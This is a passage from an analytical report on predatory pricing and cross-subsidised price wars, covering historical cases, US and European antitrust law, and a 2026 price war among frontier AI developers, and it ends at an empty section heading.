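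Rich parent companies seem to deter new competitors without spending anything. In the 2011 draft, the loans firms received from their groups had no measurable effect on entry, but the cash the groups could have sent them did. When a group's cash flow fell by more than 10%, entry into its industries rose by 2.3 percentage points. A similar rise in cash flow had no clear effect.

Newcomers were also more likely to leave within three to five years if they faced firms with rich parents. But a newcomer with a rich parent was more likely to enter and somewhat less likely to leave. The groups that could afford to enter young industries often had cash from old ones. Boutin and colleagues stress that they did not test for predation and that customers may gain from the tougher competition even if fewer firms enter.

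Laurent Frésard's *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior* (2010) found that American manufacturers with more cash went on to take sales from their rivals. Firms may save up because they expect to grow, so Frésard looked at industries where a cut in import tariffs had suddenly increased competition. Firms that had more cash than their rivals before the cut gained market share afterwards, and they gained more where the rivals had trouble raising money. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the French study, but the cash could have funded advertising, research or new factories rather than a price war.

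### Microsoft's free browser

Netscape released its Navigator web browser in 1994 and soon had most of the market. An important part of its income came from licences it sold to businesses. Microsoft, which made its money from Windows and Office, released Internet Explorer in 1995 and gave it away. According to Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's 1999 findings of fact, Microsoft was spending more than $100 million a year developing the browser, and the team grew from about half a dozen people to over a thousand. Bill Gates told the *Financial Times* in 1996 that Microsoft's business would work even if all internet software were free, and that Netscape's would not look very good.

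Microsoft did not need to charge for the browser later, because it could recoup what it spent by protecting Windows. Software that ran inside Navigator could run on any operating system, so a successful Navigator would have made it easier for people to do without Windows.

According to estimates that Microsoft itself used, Netscape Navigator's share of browser use fell from more than 80 percent in January 1996 to 55 percent in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from around 5 percent to 36 percent. Netscape made Navigator free in January 1998. That November it agreed to sell itself to America Online, then the largest American internet provider, for shares worth $4.2 billion.

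It is hard to say how much of this was due to the zero price. Microsoft built Internet Explorer into Windows and stopped computer makers from removing it. America Online had agreed to make it the standard browser for its subscribers in return for a place on the Windows desktop. Internet Explorer also got much better, and by its fourth version some reviewers preferred it. Netscape might have lost even if Microsoft had charged the same price. But without the profits from Windows, Microsoft could hardly have assigned a thousand people to a product that brought in no money.

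By the early 2000s, Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the market, and Microsoft let five years pass between versions 6 and 7. The browser stayed free, so the lack of competition hurt users through slow improvement rather than higher prices. Microsoft's victory was not permanent, however. Netscape had published Navigator's code in 1998, and the project that took it over released Firefox in 2004, supported largely by Google's payments for search traffic. McGee had said that someone would reopen the abandoned factory, and in this case someone did, after six years and with another rich company's money.

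### Jio's free calls in India

Reliance Industries earned most of its profits from oil refining and petrochemicals when its subsidiary Jio opened a mobile network in September 2016. Reliance had already spent more than $20 billion on the network. Jio charged nothing for calls or data until the end of March 2017, and calls stayed free after it began charging for data. It signed up 100 million customers in less than six months.

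About ten companies were selling mobile service in India when Jio arrived. In February 2017, the Norwegian company Telenor agreed to hand its Indian business to Bharti Airtel, the market leader, and the Tata group did the same that October. Reliance Communications, a separate company run by the brother of Reliance Industries' chairman, closed most of its mobile service at the end of 2017. Aircel filed for bankruptcy early in 2018, and Vodafone and Idea, the second and third largest operators, merged in August. That left three private operators and the state-owned ones.

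Airtel paid Telenor and Tata almost nothing beyond taking over some of what they owed for radio spectrum. Rivals sold out cheaply, as in sugar and tobacco, but to Airtel rather than to the firm that had cut its prices.

Airtel had complained to the Competition Commission of India that Jio's free service was predatory and that Reliance was using its financial strength from other markets. The Commission dismissed the complaint in June 2017 without a full investigation. Indian law forbids predatory pricing only by dominant firms, and the Commission did not consider Jio dominant because it had less than 7 percent of subscribers. The Commission also refused to treat a parent's investment in its subsidiary as an abuse, because that would discourage companies from entering new markets. A dominance test based on current market share does not account for a parent company's money, which was the source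 of Jio's strength.

Customers gained at first. Operators' average revenue from a gigabyte of data fell from 269 rupees in 2014 to about 12 in 2018, according to the Indian telecoms regulator. After the other operators had gone, all three remaining private companies raised prices in December 2019, in some cases by 40 percent or more, then by around 20 percent in late 2021 and again in July 2024. These increases reversed only a small part of the fall in data prices since before Jio's entry.

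Predation is only one reading of these events. Jio's network carried only 4G, which made each gigabyte cheaper to deliver, and a free trial is a normal way to introduce a service. Several of the companies that left had borrowed heavily to buy spectrum and were in trouble before Jio opened. The Supreme Court added to the survivors' problems in October 2019 by ordering operators to pay billions of dollars in old licence fees. Vodafone Idea, the merged company, stayed in business partly because the government converted some of its debts into shares, and by 2025 the state owned 49 percent of it. Airtel recovered after raising about $3.5 billion from its shareholders in 2019, during the price war. McGee had said the backers of an efficient firm would fund it in this way.

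### Uber's investors

Uber, which had no profitable parent, raised more than $20 billion from investors before it went public in 2019, and used some of the money to keep fares low and drivers' pay high. Sidecar, an early American competitor with far less money, closed at the end of 2015. Lyft survived because its investors were also willing to subsidize rides.

Abroad, Uber faced rivals with equally generous backers. It was losing about $1 billion a year in China when it gave up in 2016 and sold its business there to Didi for a stake of about 18 percent in the company. Two years later it made a similar deal with Grab in south-east Asia, this time for a 27.5 percent stake. Singapore's competition authority found that Grab's effective fares then rose by 10 to 15 percent, and fined both companies. As a shareholder in Grab, Uber shared in the higher fares.

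Uber made its first annual operating profit as a public company in 2023, after accumulating more than $30 billion in losses, so if its strategy was predatory, it was a slow and expensive way to make money.

### What the winners had in common

The winners usually had another advantage besides money. The shipping cartels offered a rebate, typically 10 percent, that customers lost if they used a rival line at any time in the following months. Microsoft had Windows, and Jio had a newer network than anyone else. None of these cases isolates the effect of low prices from that of the other advantage, so money alone would probably achieve less than they suggest.

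The price wars also cost them little compared with what they stood to gain. A cartel could limit its rate cuts to a single port, and another copy of a browser costs almost nothing to make. Jio had already paid for its network, much of which would otherwise have stood idle.

The losing firms seldom fought until their money ran out. More often they sold themselves, merged or accepted the winner's terms, as Telser and McGee would have expected. The rivals that held out, such as Arbuckle Brothers, Airtel and Lyft, had their own money or backers who kept funding them. Being rich gave a firm little advantage over an equally rich rival. In 2014, for example, Microsoft stopped charging phone makers for Windows on small devices, to compete with Google's free Android system. A year later it wrote off $7.6 billion on the phone business it had bought from Nokia.

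## When is selling below cost illegal?

American and European law both let a company sell below cost and cover the losses with profits from another business. In 2001, a US federal appeals court ruled that several of the contracts and design choices Microsoft had used against Netscape were illegal, but that giving its browser away was not, because even a monopolist may ordinarily offer a product for free. A below-cost price becomes illegal only if it also threatens competition. That usually means the seller dominates the market where it cut the price, or a closely linked one, or is likely to do so. American and European courts disagree about what else a victim has to prove.

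### Areeda and Turner's rule

American courts used to be hostile to large firms undercutting small ones. In *Utah Pie* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a frozen-pie maker in Salt Lake City against three national companies, even though the local firm still had the largest share of the market and was selling more pies than before.

In 1975, Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner of Harvard Law School proposed that a price below marginal cost should be illegal and a higher price legal. They used average variable cost as a practical substitute for marginal cost. A company that sells below its variable cost would save money by turning customers away, so it must have some other reason for making the sale. At a higher price, an equally efficient rival can at least cover its running costs.

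The rule made it much harder for plaintiffs to win. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan report that plaintiffs won 77 percent of cases in the decades before the article appeared, but only 8 percent in the seven years after. Courts then loosened the rule. Most presumed that a price below average variable cost was unlawful, accepted any price above average total cost, and considered intent and market structure for prices in between. Plaintiffs' success rate rose to 17 percent over the next ten years.

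### Television profits from Japan

The leading American case on cross-subsidy is the Supreme Court's *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). Zenith and another American television maker accused 21 Japanese-controlled companies of keeping prices high in Japan and using the profits to sell at a loss in America. They said the scheme had been running since 1953, and an expert put some of the losses at 25 percent of sales.

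The Court ruled for the Japanese companies by five votes to four. It reasoned that profits at home might enable them to bear losses abroad, but gave them no motive to do so unless the losses would eventually pay off. After two decades, Zenith and RCA still had the two largest shares of the American market. The Japanese companies' combined share had risen from a fifth or less to almost half, but they showed no sign of being able to charge monopoly prices. The Court expected new competitors to appear if they tried, and quoted a judge who named Korea as one place those competitors might come from. American television makers continued to disappear, and Zenith sold control of itself to LG, a Korean company, in 1995, but televisions did not become expensive.

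By this reasoning, Google's advertising profits would show only that it could afford a price war. But Google would be a more plausible predator than the television makers, because a company acting alone doesn't have to persuade 20 others to share the losses.

### Cheap cigarettes

The U.S. Supreme Court gave American law on below-cost pricing its present form in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). In 1980 Liggett, a cigarette maker nearly out of business, began selling plain-packaged cigarettes for about 30 percent less than branded ones. Brown & Williamson, whose customers were especially likely to switch, introduced its own plain packets in 1984, gave wholesalers larger rebates than Liggett did, and sold the packets at a loss for 18 months. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was trying to make it raise its prices so that fewer smokers would give up expensive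 brands. Liggett did raise its prices in 1985, and the other manufacturers followed.

A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the law tripled, but the trial judge threw out the verdict and the Supreme Court agreed with the judge. It said a plaintiff must prove two things:

- The price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs. The Court has never chosen the measure, and in this case both sides had agreed on average variable cost.
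- The seller had a reasonable prospect of recoupment, including interest on the money it had lost. Under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopoly, the plaintiff must show a "dangerous probability" of it.

When a court judges whether the victim would give in, it has to consider the two companies' relative financial strength as evidence. But if the company that cut its price is unlikely to recoup its losses, the victim loses the case however badly it was hurt, because customers have benefited from the lower price.

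The Court was especially doubtful about recoupment in an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Brown & Williamson bore all the losses, but it had only 11 or 12 percent of the cigarette market and would have had to share the benefit of higher prices with its rivals. To break even, it would have needed the industry to make about $9 in extra profit for each $1 it spent. An AI developer with a quarter of the market would need the industry to make $4. Companies in an oligopoly would also have to keep prices up without an explicit agreement, by reading one another's signals. The Court thought this unlikely but did not rule it out.

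Bolton, Brodley and Riordan think the Court was too sceptical of the evidence. The list price of plain-packet cigarettes had risen by 71 percent, against 39 percent for branded ones, and the Court did not ask how low prices might have gone without the price war. They counted 37 reported predatory pricing decisions in the six years after the ruling. Defendants won 34, and the other three cases settled.

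Liggett sued under the Robinson-Patman Act, which can reach harm to competition short of monopoly. But the Act applies only where a seller charges different buyers different prices for "commodities", which courts take to mean physical goods. Access to a model is a service, so an AI developer would probably have to sue under the Sherman Act instead and show that its rival was likely to gain a monopoly. A price war that left three developers charging more, without any agreement between them, might therefore be lawful.

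A plaintiff could try to get around this by arguing that cheap AI protects an existing monopoly. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and chatbots compete with search for some of the same questions. The plaintiff would still have to show that Google priced Gemini below cost and that the search profits this saved were worth the losses.

State law may be more promising. California's Unfair Practices Act forbids companies from selling a product or service below cost, or giving it away, for the purpose of injuring competitors. Cost includes overheads, and the plaintiff need not prove recoupment. In 2010, a California appeals court upheld an award of about $16 million against *SF Weekly*, a newspaper that had sold advertising below cost while its parent company covered the losses. But the purpose requirement protects many cross-subsidies.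 The state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a mobile network selling phones at a loss to attract subscribers would be liable only if it wanted to injure other phone sellers, not if it merely knew that it would.

### Outbidding rivals for chips

A rich developer could also hurt its competitors by paying more than they can afford for chips, electricity and data-centre space. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007). Ross-Simmons, a sawmill that had closed, said Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of alder logs to drive other mills out of business. Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65 percent of the region's alder logs, and a jury found against Weyerhaeuser.

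The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict and applied the two *Brooke* requirements to buying. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Suits* reports that, under the ruling, high bids can be illegal only if they lead the buyer to sell its own product below cost. The plaintiff must also show that the buyer is likely to recoup its losses, normally by paying less for the input once its rivals have left the market.

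So if Google bought chips that Anthropic wanted, this would not be illegal merely because Google paid too much. It is also hard to imagine a developer later forcing Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, to accept a low price. But the Court noted in a footnote that if the same companies compete for both the input and customers, the winner may be able to recoup its losses by charging customers more. Frontier developers do compete for both, whereas the Court saw no sign that Weyerhaeuser could have raised lumber prices this way.

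### Europe's stricter rules

European law forbids predatory pricing only by dominant companies, but makes cases against them easier to win. The basic test comes from a 1991 ruling on AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group. ECS, a small British competitor, had begun selling a chemical to AKZO's customers in the plastics industry. AKZO threatened ECS, then undercut its prices for flour additives, ECS's main business.

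The European Court of Justice presumes abuse if a dominant company charges less than average variable cost. A price above that but below average total cost is abusive if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The court explained that such prices could drive out firms that were just as efficient but had less money. American courts have been much more suspicious of this reasoning, known as the long-purse argument.

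The court does not require proof that a company could recoup its losses. It said so in 1996, in a case about Tetra Pak's sale of ordinary milk cartons at a loss in Italy, and again in 2009, in a case about cheap broadband from a France Télécom subsidiary. It was enough that the prices threatened to eliminate competitors. Tetra Pak was dominant in a different market, the special cartons used for long-life milk, but the two markets shared many customers and Tetra Pak was also the leading seller of ordinary cartons. The European Commission has treated Google as dominant in search since 2017. It might argue that search and chatbots are linked in the same way, though Gemini's weaker position among chatbots would make that harder.

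The nearest European case to a cross-subsidised price war involved the German post office. In 2001, the Commission found that Deutsche Post, which had a legal monopoly on most letters, had charged less than incremental cost for mail-order parcels for five years. It counted the costs that Deutsche Post would have saved by not offering the parcel service, and left out the cost of keeping a network that the law required anyway. Profits from letters allowed Deutsche Post to afford its parcel prices, but the prices were illegal because they did not cover incremental cost. The Commission imposed no fine for the prices because the cost standard had been unclear, and Deutsche Post agreed to move the parcel business into a separate company. A year later, an EU court confirmed that Deutsche Post could use profits from letters to buy into the courier company DHL, provided it had not earned them by overcharging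 or other abuses.

In Europe's most recent major case, the European Commission fined Qualcomm €242 million in 2019 for selling some of its mobile-internet chips below cost to Huawei and ZTE between 2009 and 2011 to eliminate Icera, a British competitor. It was the Commission's first predatory pricing decision since 2003, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU General Court Upholds Qualcomm's Strategic Predation as Abusive in Landmark Ruling*. Qualcomm objected that the chips made up only 0.7 percent of the market, according to Digital Watch's *Qualcomm fined €238.7 million in EU antitrust case*.

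The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2024 but slightly reduced the fine. The Commission did not have to show that the cheap sales covered a large share of the market, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Abuse of a dominant position* (2024). A dominant AI developer could therefore break the law by selling below cost to only a few important customers.

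Qualcomm appealed to the Court of Justice in November 2024, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. Any ruling will come too late to help Icera, which first complained in 2009. Nvidia bought Icera in 2011 and closed its modem business in 2015, four years before the Commission decided the case.

### Is training a cost?

The hypothetical developer from earlier spends $3 per million tokens on serving its model and $4 on training it. Whether its prices are legal depends heavily on whether the $4 counts as part of its costs.

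| Test | $10 per million tokens | $5 | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, serving cost only ($3) | Lawful | Lawful | Illegal if recoupment is likely |
| United States, serving and training ($7) | Lawful | Illegal if recoupment is likely | Illegal if recoupment is likely |
| *AKZO*, for a dominant seller | Lawful if it covers total cost | Illegal if part of a plan to eliminate a rival | Presumed illegal |
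| *Deutsche Post*, for a dominant seller ($7) | Lawful | Fails the cost test | Fails the cost test |

The American rows apply only if the seller also has a monopoly or is likely to gain one. Under *AKZO*, even the $10 price could be illegal. A dominant developer that spent more than the remaining $3 on research and overheads would be selling below average total cost, and the Commission would then need evidence of a plan to eliminate a rival.

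An American court would probably start with average variable or avoidable cost, which leaves out money the developer has already spent. If the developer trained its model last year and cuts the price today, it can ignore the $4. But if it trains another model to keep the price war going, that expense counts because the developer could have avoided it. Developers replace models so often that most of their training costs might count over a two-year price war, while in any one week serving might be the only avoidable cost.

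A court that counts training costs must decide how many tokens to spread them over. In the broadband case, the Commission spread the cost of signing up each customer over four years instead of counting it all at the start. It could similarly spread a model's training cost over expected sales, but it would need a sales forecast. If the developer could reasonably expect enough sales, even the $5 price would cover training. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-819/24 P* (2025), Qualcomm disputes in its appeal how the Commission allocated the company's one-off engineering expenses, which resemble training costs.

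### Free products, bundles and matching prices

A price of zero is below almost any measure of cost, but a free product may bring in money from advertising or from customers who later pay for a better version. In 2012, a Paris court ordered Google to pay €500,000 to a French mapmaker for giving businesses free use of Google Maps. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, after France's competition authority advised that the free maps were not predatory. A free chatbot would raise the same issues, and it would be difficult to prove that a company expected to gain from it only by driving out a competitor.

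Bundles can hide a price cut. Suppose a company sells office software for $20 a month and an AI assistant for $15, or both for $22. The bundle saves the customer $13. In 2007, a federal appeals court that covers California decided that the whole discount should be subtracted from the price of the product that faces competition. That makes the assistant's effective price $2, which would be below cost if serving each customer cost $5. The court also said that recoupment is not required for bundles, because a company can profit on the bundle while driving out a rival that sells only one of the products. For an independent developer, this may be an easier claim to win than an ordinary predatory pricing case.

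A company accused of predation often says it was only matching a competitor's price. The Robinson-Patman Act allows a seller to meet a rival's equally low price in good faith, but it is less settled whether the Sherman Act does. In Europe, the broadband ruling held that dominant companies have no absolute right to match. In AI, a match is also hard to define, because a company that charges the same price for a much better model is effectively undercutting its rival.

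### Should the law be stricter?

Bolton, Brodley and Riordan argue that American courts rely on old economics. They would let a plaintiff support a claim that recoupment is likely by showing that a price cut fits a recognised predatory strategy, such as an attack on a rival's funding. They would also consider long-run as well as short-run incremental cost, so a $5 token could be found predatory even if its price covered the cost of serving it. A defendant could justify low prices by showing that they expanded the market or brought other gains that outweighed the harm to competition.

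Other economists have proposed rules that avoid measuring costs. William Baumol suggested treating a price cut as predatory if it drove out a rival and the company reversed it within several years. The rule would discourage predators from planning to raise prices later, but an AI developer might evade it by withdrawing the cheap model and charging more for its successor.

Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein's *Venture Predation* (2023) argues that investors may fund predation even without a good chance of monopoly profits. A start-up's founders and early investors can make money by selling their shares to people who expect those profits, even if they never arrive. In AI, the independent developers could therefore be predators as well as victims. A court that asked only whether the company would recoup its losses might miss why its backers funded them.

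The usual objection to a stricter law is that it would punish real competition. The Supreme Court warned in *Brooke* that if the standard were too low, antitrust suits would become "a tool for keeping prices high". *Utah Pie* shows that the risk is real, and it would be greater in AI, where every developer spends heavily before it sells anything and nobody knows how much a model will earn. A rule that banned prices below the full cost of training and research would prohibit many ordinary price cuts. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan's proposal is more careful, because the plaintiff would still have to prove a predatory strategy and likely recoupment. But a trial would involve long arguments over forecasts and internal documents, and a developer running out of money might fail before the verdict.

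### Official action on AI prices

No competition authority appears to have found an AI developer's prices predatory. American authorities have focused more on access and distribution. The Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers discussed access to computing power, and a court order that September barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini but did not regulate its price. In the most prominent private suit of 2026, the plaintiffs allege too little competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that subscribers are suing the four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development.

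The European Commission adopted new guidelines on abuse by dominant companies in September 2026, though they are not specific to AI. A 2024 draft would have let the Commission presume that predatory pricing excludes competitors and left the company to prove otherwise. The final version retreats from that approach, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026). It treats dominance as generally unlikely, but not impossible, below a 40 percent market share, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, complains that the Commission still has too much freedom to treat vigorous competition as illegal. The Commission's AI investigations have concerned conduct other than predatory pricing, such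 as Meta's limits on rival chatbots in WhatsApp and Google's use of publishers' content.

Britain's rules on predatory pricing largely follow the European ones. In October 2025, its competition authority also gained powers to set rules of conduct for Google's search business. The powers cover AI answers within search, but the authority left out the separate Gemini assistant for now.

India has had some of the most generous offers. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* reports that OpenAI gave Indian users a year of its ChatGPT Go plan, while Google offered Jio's customers up to 18 months of Gemini Pro. Under Indian law, predatory pricing is still illegal only if the company is dominant, which is why Airtel's complaint about Jio's free calls failed. New regulations in 2025 kept average variable cost as the usual measure of cost but allow the Competition Commission to use others, including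 long-run incremental cost. The Commission's 2025 study of AI mentions predatory pricing, but ELP's *CCI publishes a market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (2025) indicates that the Commission was concerned about companies using AI to set predatory prices for other products.

China has the broadest rules on paper. Its Anti-Monopoly Law bars dominant companies from selling below cost without a good reason, and its Price Law bars any company from doing so to squeeze out competitors. In 2025, regulators summoned the big food-delivery companies over their subsidised price war. They do not appear to have taken similar action when Alibaba, ByteDance and others sharply cut the prices of their AI models in 2024.

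## Who is paying for cheap frontier AI in 2026?

OpenAI made the steepest known price cut of 2026, although it has no other business to pay for it. Google, the most obvious candidate for cross-subsidy, made a less steep cut in June, when it lowered the monthly price of its cheapest paid AI plan, which includes online storage as well as Gemini, from $7.99 to $4.99.

Prices for businesses began to fall in July. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes eight days in which Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released new models. SpaceX charged less than half as much for Grok 4.5 as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, and the two models scored similarly on coding tests. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rivalled Opus 4.8 on some tests at a much lower price.

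OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, at about the same time. Zhao's *AI's "IPO Battle of the Century"*, a Chinese article on OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic, reports that OpenAI soon cut the price of Terra by 20 percent and of Luna, the cheapest, by 80 percent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Sol already cost half as much as Anthropic's Fable 5 and that he would happily charge a quarter as much.

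Anthropic moved more cautiously. In late June it launched Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, at what it called a limited-time price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. It later cancelled a planned increase, and Sonnet 5.5, released in September, costs the same. That month OpenAI released GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna at half the previous price.

Some discounts never appear on a price list. *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting that OpenAI gave deep discounts to the coding company Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank.

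Not every price fell. OpenAI raised one price two-and-a-half-fold in September as it tried charging companies for results, according to a headline beside Zhao's article. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the same week that she would like to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens. If this kind of pricing catches on, outsiders will find it even harder to compare prices.

### What businesses actually pay

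List prices are a poor guide to spending because customers can switch to a cheaper model without any price changing. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates what its American customers actually pay. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price they paid fell 41 percent, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September.

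Part of that drop came from customers switching to cheaper models. The most capable models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent to 45 percent in a month, as companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, thinks both price cuts and this switching contributed. Average prices jumped when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and again when OpenAI launched Sol, but drifted back down each time.

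The gap between the two companies' averages also widened between the start of August and early September, as OpenAI's fell by 38 percent to 48 cents and Anthropic's fell by 22 percent to 90 cents. Businesses were then paying Anthropic nearly twice as much per token, which suggests that many of them did not see the two as interchangeable.

Anthropic says that lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is only about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, but it excludes spending lost when customers went elsewhere. Zhao reports that among some 120,000 businesses that use both companies' models, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. Price was one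 reason, but Anthropic also keeps data sent to Fable 5 for 30 days, which some customers' contracts forbid.

### Subscriptions and free credits

The largest subsidies may be in flat-fee subscriptions, though the usual way of measuring them overstates their size. Cursor, a coding company that competes with Anthropic, estimated that a user of Anthropic's $200 monthly plan could consume up to $2,000 of computing, *Forbes* reported in March 2026. A later analysis put the figure at about $5,000.

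Those figures are for the heaviest users, and they may value tokens at list prices rather than at what they cost to produce. If serving costs half the list price, someone who uses $5,000 worth of tokens a month costs Anthropic $2,500, a loss of $2,300 after the subscription fee. The loss could be smaller because coding tools send the same text to the model repeatedly, and repeated text is cheaper to process. Most subscribers use far less than the maximum, so the plan could still be profitable overall.

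Start-ups can get AI free for a while. Google has offered young AI companies up to $350,000 of cloud credits over two years, and Microsoft has offered up to $150,000. The credits pay for storage and ordinary computing as well as models, so it is hard to say how much of the discount is for AI. This kind of subsidy suits a company with a cloud business, which can give away a whole range of services and hope to keep the customer for all of them.

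### Anthropic's customers and OpenAI's investors

The two largest independent developers fund themselves very differently. In the table, OpenAI's losses for the second and third quarters exclude stock-based pay. Its second-quarter revenue is an estimate based on its loss and margin.

| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
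| First quarter | $4.7bn | –$1.7bn | $5.7bn | –$9.3bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | $6.7bn | –$10.1bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | –$0.6bn | $10.0bn | –$10.9bn |

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and a loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blames $5 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, its adjusted operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent.

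Anthropic's customers therefore cover nearly all of its costs, and most of its investors' money is still unspent. SiliconANGLE (2026) put investment in the company at more than $90 billion in the first five months of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $141 billion raised in total and $131 billion still on hand in October, so Anthropic would have used only about $10 billion of investors' money since it was founded. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line.

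Anthropic will need money to meet purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Nearly half of the total is due by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion is in deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met.

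Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare Anthropic to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter, its computing costs rose by 64 percent and its revenue by 144 percent, so the capacity it had booked was full. In the third quarter, costs rose by 77 percent and revenue by 47 percent.

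OpenAI's investors are paying for more than half of its spending. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in three months, but the loss grew too. JRJ's *OpenAI's Quarterly Revenue Soars Nearly 50%* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, adds that pay in shares came to another $2.6 billion. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March, which would last less than three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026. Advertising, which it introduced in February, was bringing in only about $1 billion a year by August.

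OpenAI's forecasts have also been unsteady. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

These losses do not prove that OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to serve. *OpenAI's Large-Model Price War*, a Chinese opinion piece by Yanwai Zhiyi, argues that Amazon's cloud business could afford its many price cuts because its costs were falling faster, whereas OpenAI covers the shortfall with investors' money. But the same article reports that OpenAI has found a way to halve its serving costs and is keeping the method secret even from most of its staff. Most of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went on research, so it could lose billions overall while still making money on every token.

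### The richer companies' money

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earned a combined operating profit of about $420 billion in 2025, counting Microsoft's financial year to June 2025. They could cover OpenAI's losses several times over, but they are also spending on a much larger scale.

| Company | Operating profit, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | First plan for capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
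| Alphabet (Google) | $129bn | $91bn | $175–185bn |
| Microsoft (year to June 2025) | $129bn | $88bn | No total given |
| Amazon | $80bn | about $130bn | about $200bn |
| Meta | $83bn | $72bn | $115–135bn |

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each planned to spend more in 2026 than they earned in operating profit in 2025. They could cover part of the difference with their own cash, because operating profit is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which uses no cash. But they have also turned to outside money. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Alphabet raised about $32 billion in February 2026, partly through a 100-year sterling bond. Alphabet later planned to raise another $80 billion.

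Little of this spending subsidises cheap tokens. Data centres last for years, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent much of their capacity to paying customers. Meta has no comparable cloud business, so its advertising profits pay for its AI more directly. But Meta also uses AI to choose posts and target advertisements, so outsiders can't easily separate the cost of Muse Spark from the cost of running Facebook.

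SpaceX can draw on the $75 billion from its June share sale. Unusually, it also supports Grok by renting computing power to Grok's competitors.

### Competitors that pay one another

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus data centres under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to InterCapital, an investment site. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, the rent is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to more than a third of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill. Some of the money that businesses pay for Claude therefore helps SpaceX sell Grok at less than half the price of Opus.

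Other rivals both supply Anthropic and own part of it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the deals with Microsoft and Nvidia. The figure for Google's investment comes from a weaker source, a consultant's website (Armbruster, 2026).

| Company | Money invested in or pledged to Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10bn, and up to $30bn more if Anthropic meets certain milestones | about $121bn on cloud services |
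| Amazon | $13bn, and up to $20bn more on similar terms | more than $100bn over ten years |
| Microsoft | up to $5bn | $30bn on cloud services |
| Nvidia | up to $10bn | No separate figure |

Anthropic has also agreed to lease $161 billion of equipment over five years from Broadcom, which helps Google to make its chips.

These investors have little formal control. Anthropic's business partners hold most of its non-voting shares, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But they have commercial influence, because more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies also sell models that compete with Claude.

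OpenAI is even more closely tied to Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of it after a reorganisation in October 2025. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that nearly half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft. When OpenAI's investors subsidise cheap tokens, much of their money may therefore become Microsoft's cloud revenue. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, also pledged up to $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026.

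### The Chinese developers

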